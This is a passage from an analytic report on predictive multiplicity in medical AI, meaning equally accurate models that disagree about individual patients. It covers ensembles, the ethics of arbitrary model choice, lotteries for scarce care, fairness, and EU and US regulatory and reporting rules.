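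The third proposal, outlier correction, reverses recorded yes-or-no outcomes in the training data to which the models gave a very low probability. The developer can then refit the models. This may help when the records contain mistakes. But if 100 patients each have a 2% risk of death, about two will die, and those deaths will look like outliers. If those patients were relabelled as survivors, the refitted models would put the risk at zero. The results compare accuracy at a cut-off of 50%, which would not show this error.

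None of the four data sets is medical. Pairwise reconciliation seems the most worth testing on patients of the three proposals, using a smaller ε near the decision threshold and checking calibration afterwards.

### The ensemble as one more choice

An ensemble is also one choice among many, since another developer might include other models, weight them differently or require a different majority. Reconciliation also requires choosing an order. On the income data, Behzad and colleagues got a final squared error of 0.155 with one order and 0.146 with another. On the rearrest data, changing the order could shift ambiguity by more than ten percentage points.

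The objection is weak when the models being averaged are random copies from one training process. Two averages of ten copies differ much less than two single copies, and a developer can make the difference as small as she likes by training and averaging more copies. The objection is much stronger for modelling choices, which nobody can sample at random. If one team averaged ten regressions and another averaged ten random forests, the two averages could still disagree about a patient however many models each team added.

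Averaging is also the wrong remedy when the hospital knows why the models differ. In the ovarian cancer experiment, the three hospitals used for training had very different rates of malignancy. Averaging their models would suit the hospital with the middle rate but not the other two. Each hospital would do better to recalibrate the models on its own patients first, then average their predictions if they still disagree.

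Haghighat and colleagues measured agreement within each set of 25 models after correcting them together, but a hospital that averaged those models would give each patient only one estimate. A more informative test would be to build two ensembles from separately trained sets of models and count the patients whose recommendations differ between them.

### Showing clinicians every answer

Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane (2026), in *Leveraging imperfection with MEDLEY*, propose showing clinicians the models' different answers instead of one combined result. MEDLEY would run a varied group of models and display both the majority and minority answers, with notes on each model's training. A doctor might then notice a rare disease that an average or a vote would have hidden.

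Abtahi and colleagues built a demonstration with more than 30 large language models and 12 invented cases. It sorts diagnoses by the share of models that produced them: at least 30%, 10–29% or less than 10%. Between 48% and 95% of the models gave the leading diagnosis, depending on the case, and one kidney case had 58 alternative diagnoses.

The demonstration shows that the software runs, but it did not test the system with clinicians or real patients, or measure its accuracy or safety. In the case labelled sarcoidosis, 95% of the models agreed on heart failure, and in the case labelled Wilson's disease, 90% agreed on post-traumatic stress disorder. If the labels are the correct diagnoses, these models agreed on a wrong or incomplete answer in both cases. European models also mentioned familial Mediterranean fever less often than American ones did, which casts doubt on whether doctors can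 use a model's origin to judge when to trust it.

A long list of answers could also overload doctors, according to Abtahi and colleagues, who suggest showing the main diagnosis first and the others on request. A risk model might need only a simpler display, such as the average estimate and the number of models on each side of the threshold.

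## Whether an arbitrary choice of model wrongs patients

Averaging and abstention reduce disagreement, but many hospitals will probably keep using one model. Suppose a hospital's only network classes a woman's breast ultrasound as malignant, and a biopsy then finds no cancer. If the hospital had trained 50 copies of the network, 44 would have classed the image as benign. That split is typical of the unstable images that Lockfisch and colleagues found. The woman was unlucky, but it is less clear that anyone wronged her.

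### Three meanings of "arbitrary"

A patient might call her result arbitrary because there was no reason for it, because nobody could have predicted it, or because it did not depend on her condition.

The hospital had a reason to use a network of this kind, since such networks do well on average, but it had no reason to use this copy instead of another. The choice of copy decided whether this woman had a biopsy. Lockfisch and colleagues call such a choice arbitrary because nothing favours one copy over its equals. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, hold that a model from the Rashomon set cannot be arbitrary, because it serves the decision-maker's purposes. Both can be right, because a hospital can have a reason to use a model from the set without having a reason to prefer one of them over the others.

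The result was unpredictable only before the network was trained. Once trained, the network always gives the same answer for the same image, so two women with identical images get the same result. The woman could not have foreseen her result, but that is also true of a blood test.

Her result depended partly on her condition and partly on the seed. Every copy used her image, and most would have agreed about a clearly benign one. Something in her scan made it hard to classify, so the answer varied with the seed. If the copies had split 25–25, choosing a seed would have been like tossing a coin, and if they had all agreed, the choice would have made no difference. The flip rate measures how arbitrary a result is in this sense.

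The choice of random seed is the clearest case of a choice made without a reason. Other causes of disagreement between models are usually less arbitrary. For example, a team might leave out a blood test because local clinics seldom order it, and a hospital can examine that reason and reject it.

### Creel and Hellman on a single decision

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that a single arbitrary decision does not in itself wrong the person it affects. Their main examples are employers and lenders. They consider several things a rejected applicant might mean by calling a lender's decision arbitrary, and conclude that the most plausible is that the lender has chosen a poor way to pursue its own aims. This would wrong the applicant only if the lender owed her a duty to make money efficiently, and nobody has a general duty to others to pursue their own aims well.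 A lender can still wrong an applicant by rejecting her because of her race or by breaking a promise about how it would decide, but these wrongs do not depend on the decision being arbitrary.

Creel and Hellman also deny that a mistake about one person shows that a method is arbitrary, because every method makes mistakes. To show that a lender's method is arbitrary, an applicant would need to show that the lender had good evidence that another method would work better overall.

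This argument does not apply directly to a hospital, whose aim is supposed to be the patient's health. A bank that picks a poor model mainly damages its own profits, but a hospital that knowingly picks one fails people it has a duty to help. Creel and Hellman allow for such duties and mention criminal justice, where so much is at stake for the defendant that there is a duty to be accurate. They add that if a decision-maker has a duty to serve the person affected, the failure to serve her explains the wrong, without any appeal to arbitrariness.

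If two copies of a model are equally good as far as anyone can tell, picking one without a reason seems to breach no duty of care, because either would serve the hospital's patients equally well. But the hospital could also have averaged ten copies, which would probably have been more accurate and, for a small network, would have taken little computation. If it could easily have done this and didn't, its patients got slightly worse care than they should have. They could make the same complaint even if the hospital had an excellent reason for choosing its copy, because the complaint is about using only one.

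### Consent and evidence-based care

Lockfisch and colleagues suggest that medicine is one of the exceptions. They tentatively argue that patients have a right to informed consent and to consistent, evidence-based and non-arbitrary treatment, so arbitrariness matters in medicine even if it does not matter in lending. They leave open how far these rights extend.

They argue that patients cannot meaningfully consent to a decision if its rationale varies unpredictably between equally valid models. But the rationale for the biopsy does not have to vary. It can be that a network with a known error rate classed the image as malignant, which the woman can weigh without knowing the random seed. Patients already agree to treatment based on blood tests without asking which of two equally accurate machines the laboratory used.

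The patient would want to know that her result was doubtful. If the hospital had run 50 copies of the model and knew that 44 of them disagreed with the result, it should have told her, because she might have preferred to have another scan first. A hospital with only one copy isn't withholding anything, but it also can't tell her whether her image is one of the doubtful ones. The right to consent is therefore a good reason to measure disagreement and to disclose it when it could change a patient's decision, but it does not make choosing one copy over another wrong.

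Consent also doesn't help patients whom the model affects before anyone speaks to them. If the model leaves a patient off a care manager's call list, she never has anything to accept or refuse.

The right to evidence-based care doesn't determine which model a hospital must use either. A doctor may prescribe either of two drugs that did equally well in good trials, and the same should apply to two well-tested models. The right gives patients a stronger objection to poor testing. A hospital that chose a network based on a small test set, or chose a risk model by its AUC without checking its performance at the decision threshold, would have weak evidence for relying on it.

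Consistency, if anything, favours using one model in every hospital. If each hospital used a different one, the results for patients with the same data would depend on where they live.

Someone might object that consistency means treating patients with the same *risk* alike. Suppose two women both have a true risk of 12%, but the model predicts 8% for one and 13% for the other, so only the second has surgery. Creel and Hellman consider a similar objection and reply that it restates the complaint about inaccuracy. Any imperfect model will lead to different treatment for some patients who should be treated alike, and using an equally good model instead would change which patients those are.

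### Variation between doctors

The hospital might tell the woman that her result would also have depended on which doctor read the scan. There is good evidence that doctors disagree. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) had 115 American pathologists each read 60 breast biopsies from a set of 240. Their diagnoses matched those of an expert panel 75% of the time. Agreement was 96% for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia, abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it. Agreement is probably higher in everyday practice, because the set included a higher share of difficult cases than pathologists normally see, and they read a single slide per case without consulting colleagues.

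These figures can't be compared directly with how often copies of a network disagree, because the pathologists had different material and more diagnoses to choose from. A fair comparison would require several doctors and several copies to classify the same images. The study does show that luck affected patients' diagnoses before hospitals had prediction models, though that doesn't make it acceptable. Hospitals try to reduce variation between doctors with guidelines and second readings, and they could try to reduce it between models too.

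The two kinds of luck also differ. A pathologist who diagnoses atypia too readily affects only the patients whose slides she reads, while a network with the same tendency could affect patients across a whole country. She may change her mind if she looks at the same slide again next month, but the network will give the same result. A second pathologist's opinion is also partly independent of hers, whereas a second hospital using the same network will only repeat the first result.

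A developer can, however, train 50 copies of a network and see which patients they disagree about, which no hospital can do with a pathologist. In this respect chance is easier to deal with in a network, and it is harder for the developer to claim not to have known about the disagreement.

The random seed also matters less if doctors often overrule the model. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that very little evidence exists on whether arbitrary differences between models affect people's decisions. The paper describes a college admissions experiment in which each reviewer sees the score from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random, to test whether decisions follow the scores. A hospital could run the same experiment with two risk models.

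### One model in many hospitals

Creel and Hellman take a different view when one arbitrary rule applies everywhere. In their example, ten of 1,000 job applicants are qualified. One model selects nine of the ten and misses Juan, and an equally accurate model selects nine and misses Alice. If every employer uses the first model, Juan never gets an interview. In their view, being shut out of a whole area of life is a serious harm that needs a justification, and the employers have none because an equally accurate model would have selected him. The exclusion is what wrongs Juan, and arbitrariness matters only because it removes a possible justification. Even a rule with good reasons behind it might not justify so complete an exclusion.

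Buying models from different companies may not prevent this if the companies train them on the same data. Creel and Hellman cite a finding that American researchers developing clinical deep learning models drew their patient data disproportionately from California, Massachusetts and New York.

Unlike job applicants, most patients go to only one hospital for a given problem. About the same number of patients will get a wrong result whether 100 hospitals use the same copy or 100 equally good ones. The choice does matter for patients whom a model assesses more than once. Suppose a small tumour looks the same on three yearly scans, and 44 out of 50 copies would detect it. If the hospital picks one copy at random and uses it every year, there is a 12% chance that it will miss the tumour all three times. If the hospital picks a copy at random each year, that chance is about 0.2%.

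But changing copies also raises the risk of a false alarm. If six of the 50 copies would class a healthy woman's scans as malignant, her chance of at least one false alarm in three years rises from 12% to 32%. The case for variety is simpler in hiring than in medicine because an unnecessary interview does a job applicant little harm.

Using different copies does not help patients whom every copy gets wrong, as happened with many of the chest X-rays. If one copy is used everywhere, a fault in it will harm more people, but doctors may notice the fault sooner because more cases accumulate, and the developer can correct it everywhere with one update.

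Creel and Hellman propose keeping a set of good models and picking one at random for each decision. In hiring, this would spread interviews among more applicants with little or no loss to employers. For a diagnosis, averaging the models' predictions seems better, because a randomly chosen model is only as accurate as a typical one in the set. Choosing at random makes more sense when there is not enough care for everyone who needs it.

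### Lotteries for scarce care

Jain and colleagues studied this situation. Suppose ten patients apply for five places in a care programme and six of them are qualified, meaning that they have the illnesses the programme is for. A model selects five patients, of whom four are qualified. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six qualified patients and four ways to choose one of the others, so 60 different selections would have done equally well. With *n* patients, *n*′ of them qualified, and *k* places, *k*′ of which go to qualified patients, the number of equally good selections is

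(*n*′ choose *k*′) × (*n* − *n*′ choose *k* − *k*′).

If 50 of 100 patients are qualified and there are 25 places, there are about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> ways to fill them so that exactly 21 go to qualified patients. Jain and colleagues call the existence of many equally good selections allocation multiplicity.

Jain and colleagues tested how many qualified patients would be selected by at least one of a set of about equally good models. They used partly synthetic records based on an American hospital that had a programme of extra care for high-risk patients. In one test, 1,000 patients competed for 250 places. Patients counted as qualified if they would have at least two chronic illnesses the following year, as 32% would. They produced between about 950 and 1,700 near-equal models with each of four methods, such as resampling the training data or changing its order. On average, about 87% of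 the patients a model selected were qualified. Depending on the method, 15% to 30% of qualified patients were not selected by any model.

At that success rate, a model selects about 219 of the 320 qualified patients and leaves out 101, or 32%. So between about half and nearly all of the qualified patients whom one model leaves out would be left out by all the others too. The problem for these patients is that the models agree too much, so few of them would benefit if each hospital used a different model.

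However, Jain and colleagues compare the models with selections that no hospital could have identified at the time, because they depend on who later turned out to be ill. A simple lottery among all 1,000 patients would give only about 32% of the places to qualified people. Jain and colleagues accept that hospitals would often need more information to find the other good selections.

They also ranked possible selections by the models' predictions and found that the share of qualified patients in the 10,000th selection was within about one percentage point of the share in the first. Swapping a few patients just above the cut-off with a few just below it is enough to produce 10,000 selections, so the result supports a lottery among patients near the cut-off, but not one that includes patients far down the list.

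The moral argument for a lottery is that people with equal claims to something scarce should have equal chances of getting it. Suppose the patients ranked 245th and 255th for the 250 places have estimates of 61% and 60%, and retraining the model often reverses their order. There is then no good evidence that one needs a place more than the other. The ranking still gives a place only to the first, whereas a lottery would give both a chance.

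Even if the random seed counts as a lottery, it is a poor one, because the hospital draws once and keeps the result for as long as it uses the model. The same kinds of patient therefore lose every year. A developer could also try several seeds and pick the one whose results he liked best. A new public draw each time, limited to patients near the cut-off, would avoid both problems. Using different models in different regions would not, because each patient would still face only one model unless she could travel.

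The case for a lottery is much weaker when care is not scarce. A clinic that can scan everyone above its threshold should decide by each patient's risk, because choosing at random between scanning and not scanning cannot give a patient a better expected result than the better of those two options.

### Fairness as a reason to choose

A developer could choose among equally accurate models for a good reason rather than at random. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) argue in *Model Multiplicity* that developers can choose among such models on other grounds, such as fairness, without giving up any accuracy. A developer therefore can't use a model's accuracy to excuse its worse effect on one group if an equally accurate model would have avoided that effect.

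Suppose two models each miss 40 of 400 heart attacks and raise the same number of false alarms. Model E misses 20 of the 200 in women and 20 of the 200 in men, while model F misses 30 in women and 10 in men. A developer who deployed F without checking for this difference would leave women worse off than E would, with no gain in overall accuracy. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue that organizations in housing, employment and credit should have a duty to search for less discriminatory models.

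However, E misses ten heart attacks in men that F would have caught, so the developer needs an argument for sharing the errors equally, in addition to showing that the totals are the same. The difference between 20 and 30 misses among 200 women could also be due to chance. And there may still be many models to choose from, as Marx and colleagues found in the rearrest data.

Equally accurate models may also share the same unfairness. Jain and colleagues compared the number of chronic illnesses among the Black and white patients whom their models selected. Even in the fairest model's selection, the Black patients had roughly 1.1 to 1.2 times as many illnesses as the white patients, which suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to get a place. With hindsight, an equally successful selection could have lowered the ratio to about 0.9. Choosing a different model from the set would not be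 enough to correct this, so the hospital would probably need better data.

Black, Raghavan and Barocas also ask why anyone should accept a bad result when an equally accurate model would have given them a better one. The hospital could tell the woman who had the biopsy that every available model makes mistakes, and that the copies that would have spared her the biopsy would have been wrong about other patients. Choosing the fairest copy would give the hospital a reason for its choice, but it would not change this answer much because the reason would have nothing to do with her.

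### What members of the public think

Philosophers and computer scientists have mostly discussed these questions without asking the people affected. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, surveyed 358 American adults. Each considered one of eight uses of AI, two of which were medical: finding possible tumours on CT scans and choosing patients for a preventive care plan. They rated the system's fairness, learned that a second model agreed with human experts just as often but made different decisions, and rated the system again.

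The average rating did not change significantly. In an exploratory analysis, people's confidence that the system would make good and fair decisions fell by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, but their willingness to accept its use rose by 0.13 points. People who considered the medical systems had initially given them nearly neutral ratings, so they may have had larger worries about AI than which model the hospital chose.

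They had much stronger opinions about what should happen when the two models disagree. Meyer and colleagues repeatedly asked them to choose between two of the options in the table. The figures are averages across all eight uses, and a score of 50% means they chose an option as often as they rejected it.

| What to do when the models disagree | Chosen when offered |
|---|---|
| Let a human expert decide | 80% |
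| Train a more complex model and use its answer | 60% |
| Give the person the better outcome | 58% |
| Keep using the original model | 42% |
| Give the person the worse outcome | 33% |
| Choose at random | 28% |

In medicine, people strongly preferred human experts even before they saw these options. When Meyer and colleagues asked an open question about what to do, 38 of 45 people in the tumour group and 35 of 43 in the care plan group suggested involving a human. In both groups, waiting 15 minutes longer to see the doctor made no clear difference to which options people chose.

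The survey may have encouraged this preference. It described the models as good because they usually agreed with human experts, which makes the expert sound like the standard of correctness. Respondents also had no information about how well doctors do on the disputed cases.

The low score for choosing at random is more surprising. Meyer and colleagues point out that a random choice is mathematically no different from keeping the original model for someone who encounters the system once, since she does not know in advance what either will decide. Yet people preferred the original model. They may value a system that gives the same answer each time, or one that somebody is accountable for.

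This is not strong evidence against lotteries for scarce care, because the description of the care plan did not mention a limited number of places. Nobody in either medical group suggested a random choice in the open answers, but five of the 46 people who considered free upgrades to empty first-class seats did, and those seats were clearly limited.

All the situations were hypothetical, and Meyer and colleagues did not tell any participants that the two models disagreed about their own case. They expect that people who knew this would rate the system as less fair. A survey of patients whose own scans the models disagreed about would better test whether people in the position of the woman who had the biopsy feel wronged.

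## Who chooses, documents and reviews the deployed model

Before a prediction model reaches patients, a developer chooses it, a regulator may have to authorize it, and a hospital buys or adopts it. Voluntary guidelines encourage developers to explain their choice and report how stable the model's predictions are. The main European and American laws require manufacturers to document the model they sell, but do not expressly require them to disclose how many equally accurate models they rejected, or how often those models would have given a patient a different result.

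### What developers report and reviewers check

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items for researchers to report when they publish a prediction model. These include the type of model, the steps in building it and, where relevant, the measures used to compare models. No item mentions the stability of predictions for individual patients.

A supplement, the *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024), also recommends that researchers who develop several models state their criteria for choosing one and explain how others can obtain all of them. It recommends that they report any checks of stability, including how much individual predictions vary between bootstrap copies.

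A team that never checked stability has nothing to report under this item and can still complete the TRIPOD+AI checklist. A team that trained 50 copies of a network might count them as one model and not mention the other 49. Collins and colleagues intended TRIPOD+AI as a minimum standard for reporting research, and it does not prescribe how to develop a model.

Reviewers can judge a model's quality with *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool with 34 questions, 16 about how researchers developed the model and 18 about how they evaluated it. The questions cover topics such as sample size, overfitting, calibration and net benefit, but not stability or the choice between equally accurate models. Reviewers assess each model separately, so two models that give conflicting predictions for many patients could both get the best rating.

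Moons and colleagues compare developing a model to manufacturing a drug or device, which happens once even if the evaluation happens many times. But unlike a drug company, which expects a second batch to match the first, a developer who retrains a network cannot expect the same predictions. A question about how much the predictions would differ after retraining would fit well in the development part of the tool.

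Riley and colleagues argue that reviewers should already rate a model at high risk of bias if its estimates are very uncertain, especially if it hasn't been tested well on new patients. They also want regulators and bodies such as NICE to have information about this uncertainty. However, PROBAST+AI defines bias as a systematic error in a model's measured performance, and instability is not that kind of error. Reviewers could more naturally treat instability as a weakness in the model's development, and the tool allows them to consider matters beyond its 34 questions.

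### European rules for medical devices

A company that sells diagnostic or prognostic software in the European Union usually has to comply with the Medical Devices Regulation. For most such software, an independent organization called a notified body reviews the manufacturer's evidence before the product goes on sale. The regulation requires software to work repeatably. A trained network can meet this requirement by giving the same answer whenever it reads the same image, even if retraining it would change the answer.

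The EU's AI Act adds further duties for high-risk systems. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a political agreement in May 2026 settled that these include AI-enabled medical devices that need a notified body's review. The table shows the most relevant duties in the Act's 2024 text.

| Provision | What it requires | What it leaves open |
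|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Key design choices and the reasons for them, with signed test reports | Whether choosing one trained copy over another is a key design choice |
| Transparency (Article 13) | Instructions that help users interpret the output and understand the system's limitations | Whether unstable predictions for some patients are a limitation |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | A design that lets people understand the system's limits and override it | How a doctor would know which predictions other copies would contradict |
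| Accuracy (Article 15) | An appropriate and consistent level of accuracy throughout the system's life | How much one patient's prediction may change between versions |

A notified body could interpret these provisions broadly and ask a manufacturer why it chose one model and how often the others gave different predictions, but the text does not clearly require it to. The right to override a prediction also does little to help a doctor who sees only one estimate and has no sign that it is unstable.

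These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. FEDIL, a Luxembourg industry federation, says the date for devices moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the date for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education.

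The rules may change again before then. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of medical device law, and Parliament's public health committee has since largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, warned in September that the reform could remove medical devices from the AI Act (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026). Some of its members certify devices, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. Parliament planned to vote on the reform in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

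### American rules for devices, hospitals and health records

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device. Most manufacturers of AI devices have to show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA therefore compares the new model with an older product, not with the other models the developer could have chosen.

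Under a 2016 US law, some software that supports doctors' decisions is not a medical device, provided that doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A risk score calculated from patient records sometimes qualifies for this exclusion, but software that analyses medical images cannot. The FDA interpreted the exclusion narrowly in its 2022 guidance and more generously in a January 2026 revision. If a score qualifies, the FDA does not review the developer's choice of model.

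For software regulated as a medical device, draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommends what manufacturers should submit about design, testing and monitoring. The FDA also lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a model and how the manufacturer will test them. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. FDA guidance is not legally binding, but manufacturers have good reason to follow it.

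Hospitals that receive federal money have a separate duty not to discriminate under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. A 2024 rule applies this duty to "patient care decision support tools", which include simple formulas as well as AI. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use factors such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The rule does not require them to search for equally accurate alternatives, though comparing two models' errors in different groups could be part of a reasonable effort.

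Another 2024 federal rule requires companies that sell certified health record software to give users information about the purpose, training data, performance and updates of any predictive tool they supply. This could help a hospital compare products, but the required information does not include how often retrained copies disagree. In December 2025 the government proposed removing this requirement, so hospitals should check the current rule before relying on it. They can also ask for the same information in a contract.

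### Testing a model before buying it

Regulators authorize products, but the hospital still has to decide which one suits its patients. Local validation can help with this choice. It means running a model on the hospital's own past patients and comparing its predictions with what happened to them. Moons and colleagues recommend that health professionals check a model's quality and its relevance to their patients before buying it.

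A fairly small test can show that a model is unsuitable. Suppose a hospital has records of 2,000 patients, of whom 100 had the disease. If a model's estimated risks add up to 150 cases, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The hospital could choose another product or ask the vendor to recalibrate the model.

Choosing between two reasonable products is much harder. Suppose product A detects 90 of the 100 cases and product B detects 85, with ten cases detected only by A and five only by B. Fifteen tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 30% of the time, so this is weak evidence that A is better.

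Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (2026), in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, write that researchers often compare models using single scores from small test sets, without confidence intervals or paired tests. They call the resulting claims of superiority "at best overstated and at worst misleading". A hospital that ranks vendors' models by local accuracy can make the same mistake.

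The table shows roughly how many patients a hospital would need for a paired test to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two products.

| Patients on whom the products disagree | Accuracy gap of 1 point | Gap of 2 points | Gap of 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 980 | 240 |
| 10% | 7,800 | 2,000 | 490 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 980 |

Only patients with the disease count towards a comparison of sensitivity. If A's true sensitivity is 5 percentage points higher than B's, and the two models disagree about 15% of cases, the hospital needs about 470 patients with the disease. At a prevalence of 5%, that means about 9,400 patients in all. A hospital that sees 2,000 suitable patients a year would need almost five years, and the vendors may have replaced both models by then. Several hospitals could pool their results, although the best product for all of them together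 might not be the best for each.

A hospital can much more easily measure how often two products disagree, because it doesn't need to know outcomes. If A and B give different recommendations to 200 of 2,000 recent patients, the true rate of disagreement is probably between 9% and 11%. Doctors could then review some of those cases to see whether one product has an obvious fault, such as trouble with images from a particular scanner.

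Reviewing two competing products takes staff time and requires both vendors to allow a trial. If the review finds no reason to prefer one, the hospital can reasonably choose on price, technical support or how well the software fits its systems. It can also require the chosen vendor to give notice of updates, label each version and provide an old version for comparison.

### When a developer retrains a deployed model

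Patients, tests and treatments change, so a model can become less accurate after a hospital installs it. Cabitza and colleagues therefore regard monitoring and recalibration as essential. But Apicella and colleagues note that retraining or replacing a model can make decisions about the same person inconsistent over time.

Suppose a clinic offers a diagnostic test to everyone with an estimated risk of at least 10%. The developer retrains the model, then runs the old and new versions on the same 10,000 recent patients, 1,000 of whom had the disease.

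| Who flags the patient | Patients with the disease | Patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions | 800 | 1,600 |
| Only the old version | 50 | 350 |
| Only the new version | 50 | 350 |
| Neither version | 100 | 6,700 |

Each version flags 850 patients with the disease and 1,950 without it, so the versions have the same sensitivity (85%), specificity (78%), accuracy (79%) and net benefit. If the developer checked only these figures, the update would seem to have changed nothing.

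But 800 patients, or 8%, would get a different recommendation. With the new version, 400 of them would be offered the test instead of being sent home. The other 400 would be sent home instead of being tested, and 50 of these had the disease. A change control plan that sets limits only for average performance would allow this update.

Of the patients who would lose the test, 12.5% had the disease, which is above the clinic's threshold. The clinic should therefore probably keep testing them, although the evidence is not conclusive because the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 16%. If the clinic tested everyone flagged by either version, it would do 400 more tests than with the new version alone and find 50 more cases.

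To find out why the recommendations changed, the developer could retrain the old version on its original data with a new random seed. If that alone changed 7% of recommendations, chance in training could explain most of the 8%, and averaging several copies before each release would reduce such changes. If it changed only 1%, the new data or design would be a more likely cause.

If the disease has become less common and the developer lowers every estimate by the same proportion, some patients will fall below the threshold but none will rise above it. In the example, equal numbers moved in each direction, so this kind of correction alone cannot explain the changes.

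If an update changes many recommendations, it would be better to investigate it than to reject it automatically under a fixed limit of, say, 5%. A good update may need to exceed that limit, for example to allow for the fall in cardiovascular disease that Pate and colleagues found, so the limit could keep an outdated model in use.

The hospital should also record which version of the model produced each estimate. If a patient's estimated risk falls from 11% to 9%, her doctor can check whether her health has improved or only the model has changed. This matters most for patients who are already receiving treatment because of an earlier estimate.

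### Publishing stability results and reasons for the choice

Miller and Blume recommend making stability checks a routine part of validation. They propose reporting risk ranges and flip rates, including whether either is higher for some groups. They also want developers to identify which modelling choices cause the instability and check whether a more stable method would predict equally well.

The main drawback of training several copies of a model is the computing time, as Miller and Blume acknowledge. The extra time is small for a regression, but training 20 copies of a large network takes about 20 times as much computing time as training one. With 20 copies, the developer would see at least one disagreement for 88% of the patients for whom one copy in ten would give a different prediction from the rest, compared with 65% with ten copies.

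A stability report could also give false reassurance, because it covers only the kinds of variation the developer tested. With a large training sample, as in the ovarian cancer experiment, a company could truthfully report that resampling hardly changed its model's estimates, even if a competitor's model often gave conflicting estimates for the same patients. Developers should therefore state in the report what they varied, and hospitals would still need to compare products.

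Explaining the final choice takes much less work. The expanded TRIPOD+AI checklist already recommends it for published studies that develop several models, and one paragraph may be enough. But a developer can invent a reason afterwards, or cite a lead in AUC that is too small to mean anything. To prevent this, she could write down the selection rule before seeing the test results, then report how many candidates she trained and how well the runner-up did. If nothing separated the candidates, she could say that she used the first seed.

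### Keeping the discarded models

If developers kept their discarded models, an auditor could later run them on a disputed case. Storage is cheap, since fifty copies of EfficientNetB4, one of the image networks that Lockfisch and colleagues trained, would take up about 4 gigabytes at the usual four bytes per weight. Keeping old software working for years would cost more. Developers would also have to protect the models, because trained networks can sometimes reveal information about the patients in their training data.

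The AI Act requires manufacturers to keep technical documentation for ten years after a product goes on the market, but it does not expressly require them to keep rejected models. The expanded TRIPOD+AI checklist recommends only that researchers describe the availability of all the models they developed.

A more serious problem is that an audit could mislead people through hindsight. Suppose the deployed copy misses a patient's cancer, and each of 49 discarded copies independently had only a 5% chance of detecting it. There is still a 92% chance that at least one of them did. A lawyer could present that copy as the model the hospital should have used, although nobody could have known in advance which copy would detect the cancer. An auditor should therefore report how many copies disagreed with the deployed one, not just whether any did.

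Such a rule could also discourage careful work. A developer who trained 50 copies to check stability would give critics 49 alternatives, while one who trained a single copy would have none to hand over. Requiring every developer of a high-risk model to train and keep the same small number of copies would remove the incentive to train only one, but it would make large models more expensive to develop.

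### A second assessment for patients

Patients could also have a right to ask for another assessment when a model has influenced their care. European law provides only part of this. The EU's data protection law gives people the right to contest certain decisions based solely on automated processing and to have a human intervene. These rights usually won't apply if a doctor makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about credit scores, however, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A patient might make the same argument about a hospital whose staff almost always follow a risk score, but it is uncertain whether a court would agree.

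The AI Act as adopted in 2024 also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. The right covers listed uses such as emergency triage, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. Where it applies, it entitles people to an explanation of the first result but not to a second assessment.

The time doctors spend on reviews depends on how many patients request one. If a model assesses 10,000 patients a year, 3% of them request a review and each review takes 20 minutes, doctors would spend 100 hours a year on reviews. Any further scans or blood tests would add to this.

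The patients who ask for a review may not be the ones who most need it. Confident and well-informed patients are more likely to complain, and others may never know that a model assessed them. A hospital could reach more of the patients who need a review by running a second model on everyone and automatically sending doctors the cases where the two models disagree. This would be a form of abstention, and it would help only if doctors judged those cases well.

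A right to ask for a second assessment would still be useful, because a patient may have relevant information that the model doesn't use. The woman with the swollen leg could tell her doctor that she had spent most of last week in bed, which was not one of the model's predictors. Running the same model again would give the same answer, so the second assessment should come from a doctor who can examine her and order another test. Riley and colleagues also suggest that if a patient's estimate is very uncertain, she and her doctor may reasonably decide not to use the model.
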